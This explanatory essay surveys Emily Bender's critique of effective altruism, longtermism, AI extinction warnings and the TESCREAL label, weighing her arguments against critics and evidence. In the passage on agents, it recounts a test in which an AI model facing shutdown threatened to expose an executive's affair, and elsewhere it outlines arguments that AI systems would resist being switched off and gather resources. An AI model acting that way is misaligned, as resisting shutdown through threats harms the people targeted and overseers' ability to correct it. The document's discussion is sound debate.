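# Emily M. Bender on effective altruism, longtermism and the TESCREAL critique

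## Who is Emily Bender, and which movements does she criticise?

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI systems think, or soon will. Since 2023 she has directed much of her criticism at effective altruists, longtermists and others who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. In her view these movements rest on false claims about the technology. She also objects that they draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that their money shapes AI safety research and policy.

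Bender told the journalist Justin Hendrix in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023) that one strand of her research is multilingual grammar engineering, which means writing grammars of many languages in a form that computers can use. Around the end of 2016, she also began to work on the social effects of language technology. Both interests bear on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and underlie chatbots and AI agents. Bender thought that people misunderstood what these models do, and that the misunderstanding itself caused harm.

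### Stochastic parrots and an octopus

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) made Bender known outside linguistics. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru were joint first authors, and Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were co-authors. Mitchell, who like Gebru worked at Google, signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"; Bender's 2022 slides for a talk on the paper give her real name and add three more collaborators. According to Science for the People's magazine article *Stochastic Parrots*, the four submitted the paper in October 2020 and Google fired Gebru after she refused to take her name off it. Google maintained that she had resigned, and the dispute made the paper famous well beyond its field.

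In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Bender and her colleagues asked whether anyone had considered the risks of building ever larger language models. The largest 2019 model in the paper's survey had 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest from early 2021 had about 1.6 trillion. The researchers pointed to the energy that training consumes. They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents the views of people who already dominate it, and that the training datasets are too large for anyone to document properly. They also warned that readers take fluent machine text to be meaningful when it is not. These harms affect people alive now, and Bender has judged warnings of extinction from that standpoint ever since.

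Bender's view of what an LLM is comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). It separated form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which it defined as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding e means working out i. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn i. They illustrated this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat over an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender still holds this view. In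 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, she writes that today's chatbots are also fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form", and that readers supply the meaning, because people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it.

Much of her case against claims of existential risk depends on this theory. If an LLM has no access to meaning, a bigger LLM is not a step towards a machine with a mind, and forecasts of what such a machine might do belong with science fiction. But Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Developers also train current chatbots on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the theory may not apply to them. Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they put the bear question to GPT-2,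 an OpenAI model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots in 2026 answer the question sensibly, so the example no longer supports her, though this does not settle whether chatbots understand anything in Bender's sense.

### The movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and then funds and staffs them. Its members have paid for malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming and work on AI. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important moral considerations. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Longtermists have a clear reason to care about such risks, but people can object to extinction without being longtermists, because it would also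 kill everyone now living. Rationalism here means the online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong, and has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of that name.

These movements developed through a fairly small number of people, many of them in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later focused on the danger of superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into academic use, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute sponsored the blog where Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays that formed the initial content of LessWrong in 2009. Also in 2009, two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities.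 Much of organised effective altruism grew out of it. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, and both he and MacAskill later wrote books that introduced a wide audience to longtermist ideas.

Shared funders strengthened the links between these movements. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported global health charities as well as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried set up the openly longtermist Future Fund, with MacAskill among its advisers. It lasted until his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

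The four movements overlap but are distinct. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and reject longtermism, and many people who fear AI have never called themselves rationalists. One of the main disputes between Bender and her critics is whether it is fair to treat such groups as a unit. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres do so with the acronym TESCREAL, which covers rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other futurist movements, and Bender has adopted the term.

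Bender's work belongs to AI ethics, which is research and advocacy on harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from AI, often including loss of human control over it. The two fields overlap, since a system that discriminates is also unsafe, but they developed with largely different people and funders.

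### Where she makes her case

Bender co-wrote nearly all of what she has published on these movements, which affects how much a reader can infer from it about her own views. The 2026 encyclopedia article is the safest guide to her considered opinion because she is its only named author. Her social media threads are also her own, but she writes them quickly and usually in response to something that has just annoyed her. In March 2023, Bender and her three named co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper replied to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Each of them endorsed the whole reply, and nobody outside the group can tell who contributed which sentence.

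The largest body of material is a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which Bender presents with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The podcast began in the summer of 2022, when Bender came across a blog post by a Google vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, with an estimated reading time of sixty minutes. She usually critiqued such pieces in a thread, but this one was too long. As Bender and Hanna recall in *The AI Con* (2025), she asked a group chat whether anyone would help her give it the treatment of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. Hanna was a fan of the show, though Bender had never watched it. They planned one live stream, needed three to finish the post, and kept going.

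The streams became a podcast in spring 2023. By September 2025, it had reached episode 63 and 250,000 downloads, about half of them from that year. The streams covered effective altruism early on. According to DAIR's episode list, one of the first half-dozen was about an essay contest run by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

Transcripts identify who said what, which is useful because guests often make the boldest claims. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), for instance, the guest, policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, while Bender advised following the money. Episode descriptions carry no byline, so their wording is attributable to the show rather than to Bender.

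The podcast's newsletter needs the same care. Bender signed *Resistance Isn't Denialism* in January 2026 by herself, and the archive has other posts that she wrote with the journalist Decca Muldowney, who checked the facts in *The AI Con*. But *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025), an attack on the senator's warnings of existential danger, is by Muldowney alone. ("Mathy maths" is one of the joke names that Bender and Hanna use for AI.)

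Bender and Hanna mock AI hype deliberately, partly for morale and partly as a tactic. Bender calls this "ridicule as praxis", meaning ridicule as a form of political action, and said in an episode with the researcher Ali Alkhatib that it was meant to be cathartic. Critics of AI attract a good deal of abuse, and Bender and Hanna write that joking about the hype with colleagues kept them going. In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), one of the pair explained that hype makes text generators seem more than they are, and that laughing at them shows the public that the emperor has no clothes. On this view, a solemn rebuttal concedes too much. Some listeners have asked the hosts to admit that the technology is impressive before criticising it. Hanna answered in the 2023 interview with Hendrix that AI already has legions of people to celebrate it.

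The hosts open each episode by promising to find the worst of AI hype, and they do, so the show is a poor guide to the best case that an effective altruist or a safety researcher can make. Listeners do get a good sense of what Bender finds absurd, though she could not show all of it to be wrong.

*The AI Con*, which Bender and Hanna published in May 2025, is more useful in that respect. In *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), a second interview with Hendrix, Bender said that on the podcast they are always reacting to something, whereas in the book they had to make a case that stood on its own. The book has endnotes, and one of its seven chapters deals with "doomers" and "boosters", their words for those who expect AI to bring catastrophe and those who expect it to bring abundance. The whole book is joint work, so its claims are best credited to both.

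Her main interventions on the subject since 2023 are these:

- March 2023: joint statement with Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the letter calling for a pause.
- Spring 2023: stream with Hanna on the same letter and on claims that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence.
- July 2023: her own blog post rejecting talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics.
- August 2023: opinion piece with Hanna in *Scientific American*, on real harms against "end-of-humanity hype".
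- Spring 2024: podcast episode with Mitchell on fears that LLMs may one day deceive people on purpose.
- 21 April 2025: *AGI* (2025), an episode with Hanna on *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress.
- May 2025: *The AI Con*, with Hanna.
- 4 May 2026: episode with Hanna and Maréchal on Sanders's panel about existential risk.
- 25 June 2026: the encyclopedia article, in which Bender endorses the TESCREAL argument under her own name.
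- 3 August 2026: *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* episode with Hanna on MacAskill's article about AI consciousness, also the subject of a thread by Bender.
- 5 October 2026: short podcast item on effective altruists' anger at someone "torturing LLMs".
- 16 November 2026: episode with Hanna on leading Democrats' ties to the tech industry and to "AI safety" groups.

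## Why does she reject longtermism and warnings of AI catastrophe?

Bender's quarrel with longtermists reached the news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter on AI. More than 33,000 people eventually signed it, asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

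The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender replied in a thread that the paper had argued nearly the opposite, since it counted the claim that language models have such intelligence among the harms. She agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race. But in a post quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she wrote that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that nobody was in the process of doing so. She worried instead about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one. She liked several of the letter's policy proposals, including watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability, as long as the liability fell on people and corporations.

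Two days after the letter appeared in the press, she, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell issued their joint statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as systems for tracing where an image or text came from, but felt that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions alone. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", which ignores the harm that deployed AI systems do today.

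They wanted regulators to act on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies, a phrase quoted in Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* lists transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Companies would have to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4".

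But the letter is an odd target for an attack on longtermism. The institute has longtermist connections, but the signatories asked about lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. A person can worry about both without having any view on the far future.

### The arithmetic of future lives

Critics call longtermism dangerous largely because of one calculation, which multiplies by the number of people who might live in the future. The philosopher Alice Crary traces the calculation's history in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026). In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article, Bostrom argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives if they were simulated on computers. When Maréchal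 remarked on Bender and Hanna's podcast in May 2026 that effective altruists claim to represent billions of people not yet born, Bender added, "10 to the 58, in fact", and called the number very specific and very ridiculous.

Suppose that a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by 10^-30, which is far too little for anyone to detect. With 10^58 future lives at stake, the grant saves 10^28 of them in expectation. That is more than 10^18 times the number of people alive today, which is about 8 × 10^9. A reduction in risk of about 8 × 10^-49 would be enough to match saving everyone now alive. Even if the 10^58 figure has only a one per cent chance of being right, the required reduction rises only to about 8 × 10^-47.

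Bender has good reason to object to this sum. Anyone who accepts it can justify neglecting almost any living person for a sufficiently grand project, and nobody can tell whether a given project lowers the risk by 10^-30 or raises it by the same amount. Philosophers sympathetic to longtermism also worry about this, and call it the problem of fanaticism. The sum also assumes that creating a happy person is comparable in value to saving one, which many people deny.

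Bender and Hanna make a version of this objection in *The AI Con*, writing that longtermists discount suffering today because they want to prepare the way for trillions of future humans in space. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and is sympathetic to effective altruism, replies in his review, *"The AI Con" Con*, that this gets the reasoning backwards. He says longtermists start from the premises that future people matter, that there will be many of them and that we can affect their lives. Neglecting the present would at most follow from those premises, and a longtermist can resist that conclusion. A longtermist may even see nothing good in creating extra people, and care only that those who do live later live well. Adelstein also points out that charities funded by effective altruists save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. This fairly answers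 the charge that the movement ignores the poor, but it doesn't make it any safer to base decisions on multiplying by huge numbers of future people.

Most current warnings about AI don't depend on longtermism. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works on AI safety, observes that forecasts of when dangerously capable AI will arrive have shortened from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. He has used longtermist arguments and still thinks them valid, but he now calls them "unnecessarily roundabout" because the people at risk include his readers. As Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", which would be reason enough for alarm without counting 10^58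 future lives.

The same calculation gives smaller numbers if it counts only people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. To match the 50,000 lives a year that Adelstein mentions, a year's work on AI safety would have to lower the risk by about six in a million. Nobody can measure so small a change either, but governments make guesses of roughly this kind when they prepare for pandemics. So even if Bender is right about astronomical numbers, her answer to Coxon depends on the danger itself being unreal.

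### Are the feared systems imaginary?

Häggström sets out the case for danger in three steps. The first is that people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take power, and the second is that they can do it fairly soon. The third is that the machine may pursue other goals at our expense unless people solve alignment, which means giving it goals that fit human values. Two ideas support the third step. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

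Bender rejects the first step in these warnings, that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, is coming. On the May 2026 podcast, she and Hanna played a clip of the AI researcher David Krueger saying he would be surprised if it took twenty years. Bender replied that she would be surprised too, because "I think it's never gonna happen". *The AI Con* is nearly as firm, calling the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommend that passage to anxious readers in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*.

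Her confidence comes partly from her view that LLMs manipulate form without meaning, and partly from the vagueness of the terms used for AI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) point out that people tend to choose definitions that suit them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has admitted that he has no pithy definition. In her encyclopedia article, Bender also criticizes the term "artificial intelligence" as vague. She argues that computer scientists coined it in the 1950s as a label for a funding proposal, and that people now apply it to protein-folding software, chess programs and face matching.

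Adelstein answers that philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge either, yet people still know things. He is right that a vague word can refer to something real, and the vagueness of "AGI" is no reason to think AI will never gain a particular ability. It does make forecasts hard to test, because a prediction of AGI by 2028 can hardly be proved wrong if nobody has said what would count as AGI.

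Bender's objections to the evidence were better, at least in May 2026. Krueger had said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate research. Hanna asked what his evidence was. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%, but she dismissed the test because success on such tests may be a poor guide to success at work. Bender added that outsiders can't inspect the training data, so it might have contained the answers.

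By the end of the year there was evidence that those objections don't address. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). There was no published solution for them to memorise. The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) addresses Hanna's complaint more directly, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later the figure was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research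 tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten AI-generated solutions to open mathematical problems. Bender and Hanna (2026) responded in *Working 9 to Hype*, discussing a *Scientific American* report in which mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct. By Bender's summary, OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade, then published solutions that combined other people's recent work without citing it. A similar dispute followed the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. These complaints about credit are serious, but they don't make the proofs wrong, and Bender didn't say that they were.

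The results refute the idea that systems built on language models can only reshuffle what they have memorised. They also make "never" much harder to defend, since Bender's confidence rested largely on a theory of what such systems could not do. They don't show that superintelligence is coming. The best agent still failed more than half of the freelance projects, and a machine might prove theorems brilliantly without being able to run a company, let alone seize a country. The results also don't establish that a very capable system would have dangerous goals. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved this, though he thinks it would be foolish to ignore the support for it.

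Bender often discusses AI catastrophe together with AI consciousness, which is a separate question. *The AI Con* summarises the doom scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have their own preferences. Adelstein calls this misleading, because a system that carries out long-term plans could kill people without feeling anything. In August 2026 Bender wrote a thread about an article by MacAskill on AI consciousness, and she and Hanna also discussed the article in an episode. In their September reading list, Bender and colleagues describe that episode as an attack on claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". The episode also covered OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the singularity, a point of runaway technological change, had already arrived.

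She usually responds to questions about machine minds by refusing the comparison with people. When the journalist Robert Wright asked how she could know that AI systems aren't conscious, when nobody can be certain even about other humans, she said that she doesn't converse with people who won't take her humanity as an axiom. One can sympathise, but Wright hadn't denied her humanity, and she didn't answer his question. Whether AI systems are conscious matters a good deal for whether people could wrong them, as does MacAskill's subject, but much less for whether they could harm people.

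### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender's second argument is that when newspapers and legislators focus on the risk of extinction, they have less time for biased software and underpaid data workers. Because attention is limited, this argument would have some force even if the danger were real. Sinha complains that in September 2026 safety concerns "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI", and estimates that this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter.

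That assumes a fixed supply of attention. Häggström points out that worry about extinction might instead make people take AI more seriously in general, and that some of the extra concern could extend to discrimination or surveillance. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and he cites two early attempts to answer it. Grunewald (2023) tracked measures of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year, although much else was happening at the time. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics.

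The largest test is by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

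This is strong evidence against the claim that stories of doom crowd present harms out of people's minds, but weaker evidence about institutions. A survey taken just after someone reads a few headlines can't show what editors put on the front page or how senators spend their time, and Bender cares about senators at least as much as about the public. Her own example doesn't help her much, though. On the May podcast, she recalled that one of the nine AI Insight Forums Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023 dealt entirely with existential risk, which left eight for everything else.

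The distraction argument also depends on the argument before it. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, then attention to that danger is not a distraction, even if other causes suffer somewhat. Häggström notes that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics and rarely include a detailed case against the risk itself.

### Who is responsible when a machine does harm?

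Bender has objected since 2023 to wording that attributes to AI what people do with it. In her thread on the pause letter, she complained that the phrase "AI-caused harm" makes it sound as though nobody decided to deploy the system. Maréchal made the argument most fully on the May 2026 podcast. She said that people who fear AI like to compare it with nuclear weapons, but nobody talks as if the bombs had agency, since everyone understands that governments build and use them. Talk of rogue AI, she argued, attributes agency to an imagined future being and excuses the people who build AI, sell it and profit from it, and Bender agreed. Hanna similarly said that Krueger should have asked who connects these tools to critical systems.

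Bender also objected that an AI treaty would be about what companies do, whereas nuclear treaties are promises by governments about their own conduct. But governments make treaties about what companies do as well. The Montreal Protocol obliged governments to stop private firms from producing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it worked.

Krueger said he was worried about agents rather than chatbots. Bender replied that an agent is a text generator that someone has connected to other programs, which lets it take "random actions" in the world. A safety researcher could make most of his case from that description. Another panellist, the physicist Max Tegmark, described an experiment in which an Anthropic model, told it would be shut down, threatened to expose an executive's affair. Bender called this interactive fiction, and the company and the affair were indeed invented. But if someone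 had connected the model to a real company's email, a real executive would have received the threat.

A company also isn't excused by saying that its product may get out of control. A laboratory that releases a virus is to blame for the epidemic, even though nobody there directs its spread. Bender said in the same episode that viruses and bacteria can kill us without any contest of intelligence, which is close to what people who fear AI have in mind.

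The argument is stronger as a warning about the excuses firms make. In the August episode, she and Hanna discussed a lawsuit in which 26 Meta employees allege that internal AI tools selected them for dismissal, using scores that penalised people who had taken medical or family leave. Meta says people, not AI, made the decisions. Bender suspected that somebody had simply approved the software's output. A law that holds the employer responsible in either case would address this, and such a law is compatible with worrying about extinction.

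### Two sides of one coin

In chapter 6 of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna write that doomers and boosters both think the development of AI is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". Bender and Hanna reject alignment research because they say it too takes the inevitability of AI for granted.

That description fits some people. Häggström, who is no ally of Bender's, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and kept racing to build it. He also says that until about 2022 safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing down, for fear of looking like Luddites. But the people who signed the pause letter in good faith can't have thought AI was inevitable, or they would not have asked the labs to stop. Adelstein makes the same point about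 alignment by noting that a government can plan for a biological attack without believing one is bound to happen.

Doomers and boosters both believe that very powerful AI is possible, but so does anyone who wants to ban it. Häggström would rather group AI ethics and AI safety together against the accelerationists, who see regulation as the main threat. His grouping is a better predictor of people's positions on questions such as whether companies should face binding rules than grouping doomers with boosters.

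The chapter also covers a danger that Bender and Hanna do take seriously, climate change. They set out how much energy AI uses and argue that its growing demand hinders decarbonisation. Adelstein responds that a hundred prompts account for about 0.1% of a person's daily power use. That may reassure an individual user, but a grid operator deciding whether to close a gas plant has to supply the total, including the power for training. In the August episode, Bender pointed out a similar error in a *Forbes* article that compared AI's footprint with those of other digital activities. The article warned that one email's footprint is tiny but that of billions a day is not, yet it gave no such warning about AI images. Some boosters say that advanced AI will make up for its emissions by solving climate change, but that is a reason to build more data centres only if such AI arrives in time.

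## What does the TESCREAL label claim, and does it hold up?

When Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters two sides of one coin, they draw on a larger theory about where both camps came from. Gebru used the same image in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Torres from 2023. The two had been writing a paper about eugenics and the pursuit of AGI, and kept having to stop and explain which movements each person belonged to. Torres suggested naming the whole cluster first. As Gebru recalled on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Torres offered her a veto because the acronym was so strange. She let it stand, and the letters cover these movements:

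- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s and prized boundless expansion.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI will one day improve itself so fast that it soon far exceeds us.
- **Cosmism:** in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
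- **Rationalism:** Yudkowsky's community, which tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism:** the effort to do the most good.
- **Longtermism:** giving great moral weight to the far future.

The first four letters of TESCREAL stand for one family of ideas. Torres describes singularitarianism as a version of transhumanism and cosmism as transhumanism "on steroids". Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, treats cosmism and extropianism as near-synonyms in a reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024). The dispute is mostly about how closely rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism belong to that family.

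### The paper's argument

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in *First Monday* in April 2024. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. To explain why so many researchers treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, they argue that the values behind much of this effort come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that, as a result, racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain common in the movement to build AGI. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

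The point about testing is sensible, since nobody can check a product for every use if its makers haven't said what the uses are. Testers can still measure particular dangers, such as skill at hacking. The argument also doesn't depend on any claim about eugenics.

The rest of the argument mixes claims that need different evidence. The claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics is historical, and letters, books and membership lists can settle it. The claims that the seven movements share people and institutions, and that their ideas drive the race to AGI, are sociological, and the second also requires some idea of what would have happened without them. The charge that the movements are bigoted or dangerous is moral, and depends on what their members believe and do now. A reader can accept the historical claim and reject the moral charge, or the reverse.

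### One movement or seven?

Bostrom is Torres's best example of the overlap. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, and he helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru adds that members of the different groups attend the same conferences. Torres also speaks from experience, having spent years as a longtermist and worked as a research assistant on a book by Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity.

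Brennan concedes much of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the near future will be very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted. On this reading, the acronym is useful to outsiders who don't know which assumptions the two sides share.

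Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but have no interest in living forever or settling space. The group Globaia, in its summary of the paper, rightly cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described. Torres is less careful in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), which says that effective altruism in Silicon Valley means longtermism, and that longtermism is "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on a utilitarian foundation. That definition of longtermism can't be right, because someone who works on preventing pandemics for the sake of future generations is a longtermist whether or not they want anyone to leave Earth. Some longtermists also ask governments to restrain AI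 companies, which conflicts with libertarianism.

The sociologist James Hughes, a veteran of the transhumanist movement, and Eli Sennesh object from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they argue that the label lumps together incompatible philosophies and ignores a long tradition of socialist futurism. History supports the second point. In 1929 the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined altered bodies and space colonies, and the essay *Cosmos-politanism* traces both socialist and liberal forms of transhumanism from the interwar years to the present. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who base their case on published texts and public affiliations and don't need to assume a secret plot.

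Torres has accepted part of this criticism. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius), the interviewer, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine, recalled that people he met around 2007 to 2010 talked about living longer and hardly ever about sacrificing the living to imaginary future people. Torres replied, "That sounds right to me," and said that humanity's future potential was central to longtermism. So not all the TESCREAL ideologies share the idea that Torres finds most dangerous.

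### Do these ideas explain the race to AGI?

There is good evidence that the TESCREAL ideologies helped to start the push to build AGI. Gebru points out that DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg she places in the bundle, set out to build AGI when most researchers laughed at such talk, and that OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In a 2023 post, OpenAI's Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Torres's newest example is a November 2026 *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, which describes his links to effective altruism and rationalism and reports that in 2007 he was telling a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

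Many of the people the theory covers want to stop the race, an obvious difficulty that this history helps with. According to an article in Salon (2024), the loudest doomers did a disproportionate amount to launch and sustain the race. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the bundle to build AGI before anyone else does. That fairly describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Yudkowsky, who has asked for a halt that would bind everybody. Believing that AI is dangerous can lead someone either to found a laboratory or to demand that governments close it, so we can't predict from the belief alone which they will do.

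The theory also explains why a few people started pursuing AGI early much better than it explains why the world's largest companies followed. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* offers a more commercial explanation, in which companies such as OpenAI revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Bender herself supplied some evidence for this view in May 2025, when she and Hanna appeared on the linguistics podcast *The Vocal Fries*. She mentioned a leak according to which OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a system that would earn $100 billion, a goal investors can share without holding any TESCREAL beliefs. Meta also joined the race, though Mark Zuckerberg has no comparable history in these movements.

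### The eugenics argument

Torres divides eugenics into two waves. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to change the population by controlling who had children. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people under a law it repealed only in 1979, according to Seen & Unseen. The second wave came with genetic engineering in the 1970s and later hopes for nanotechnology and AI, which seemed to offer ways to improve people directly instead of over many generations. Transhumanists went further and asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human.

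Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is the best-supported part of the argument. The biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its modern name in the 1950s, was an ardent eugenicist. At a symposium in 1962 he was still warning that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that the quality of its genes was declining. Gebru had expected the connection between eugenics and AGI to be subtle, and was surprised by how direct it was when she read Goertzel. His 2007 book helped to popularise the term AGI, and he hoped to create minds that go beyond human ones.

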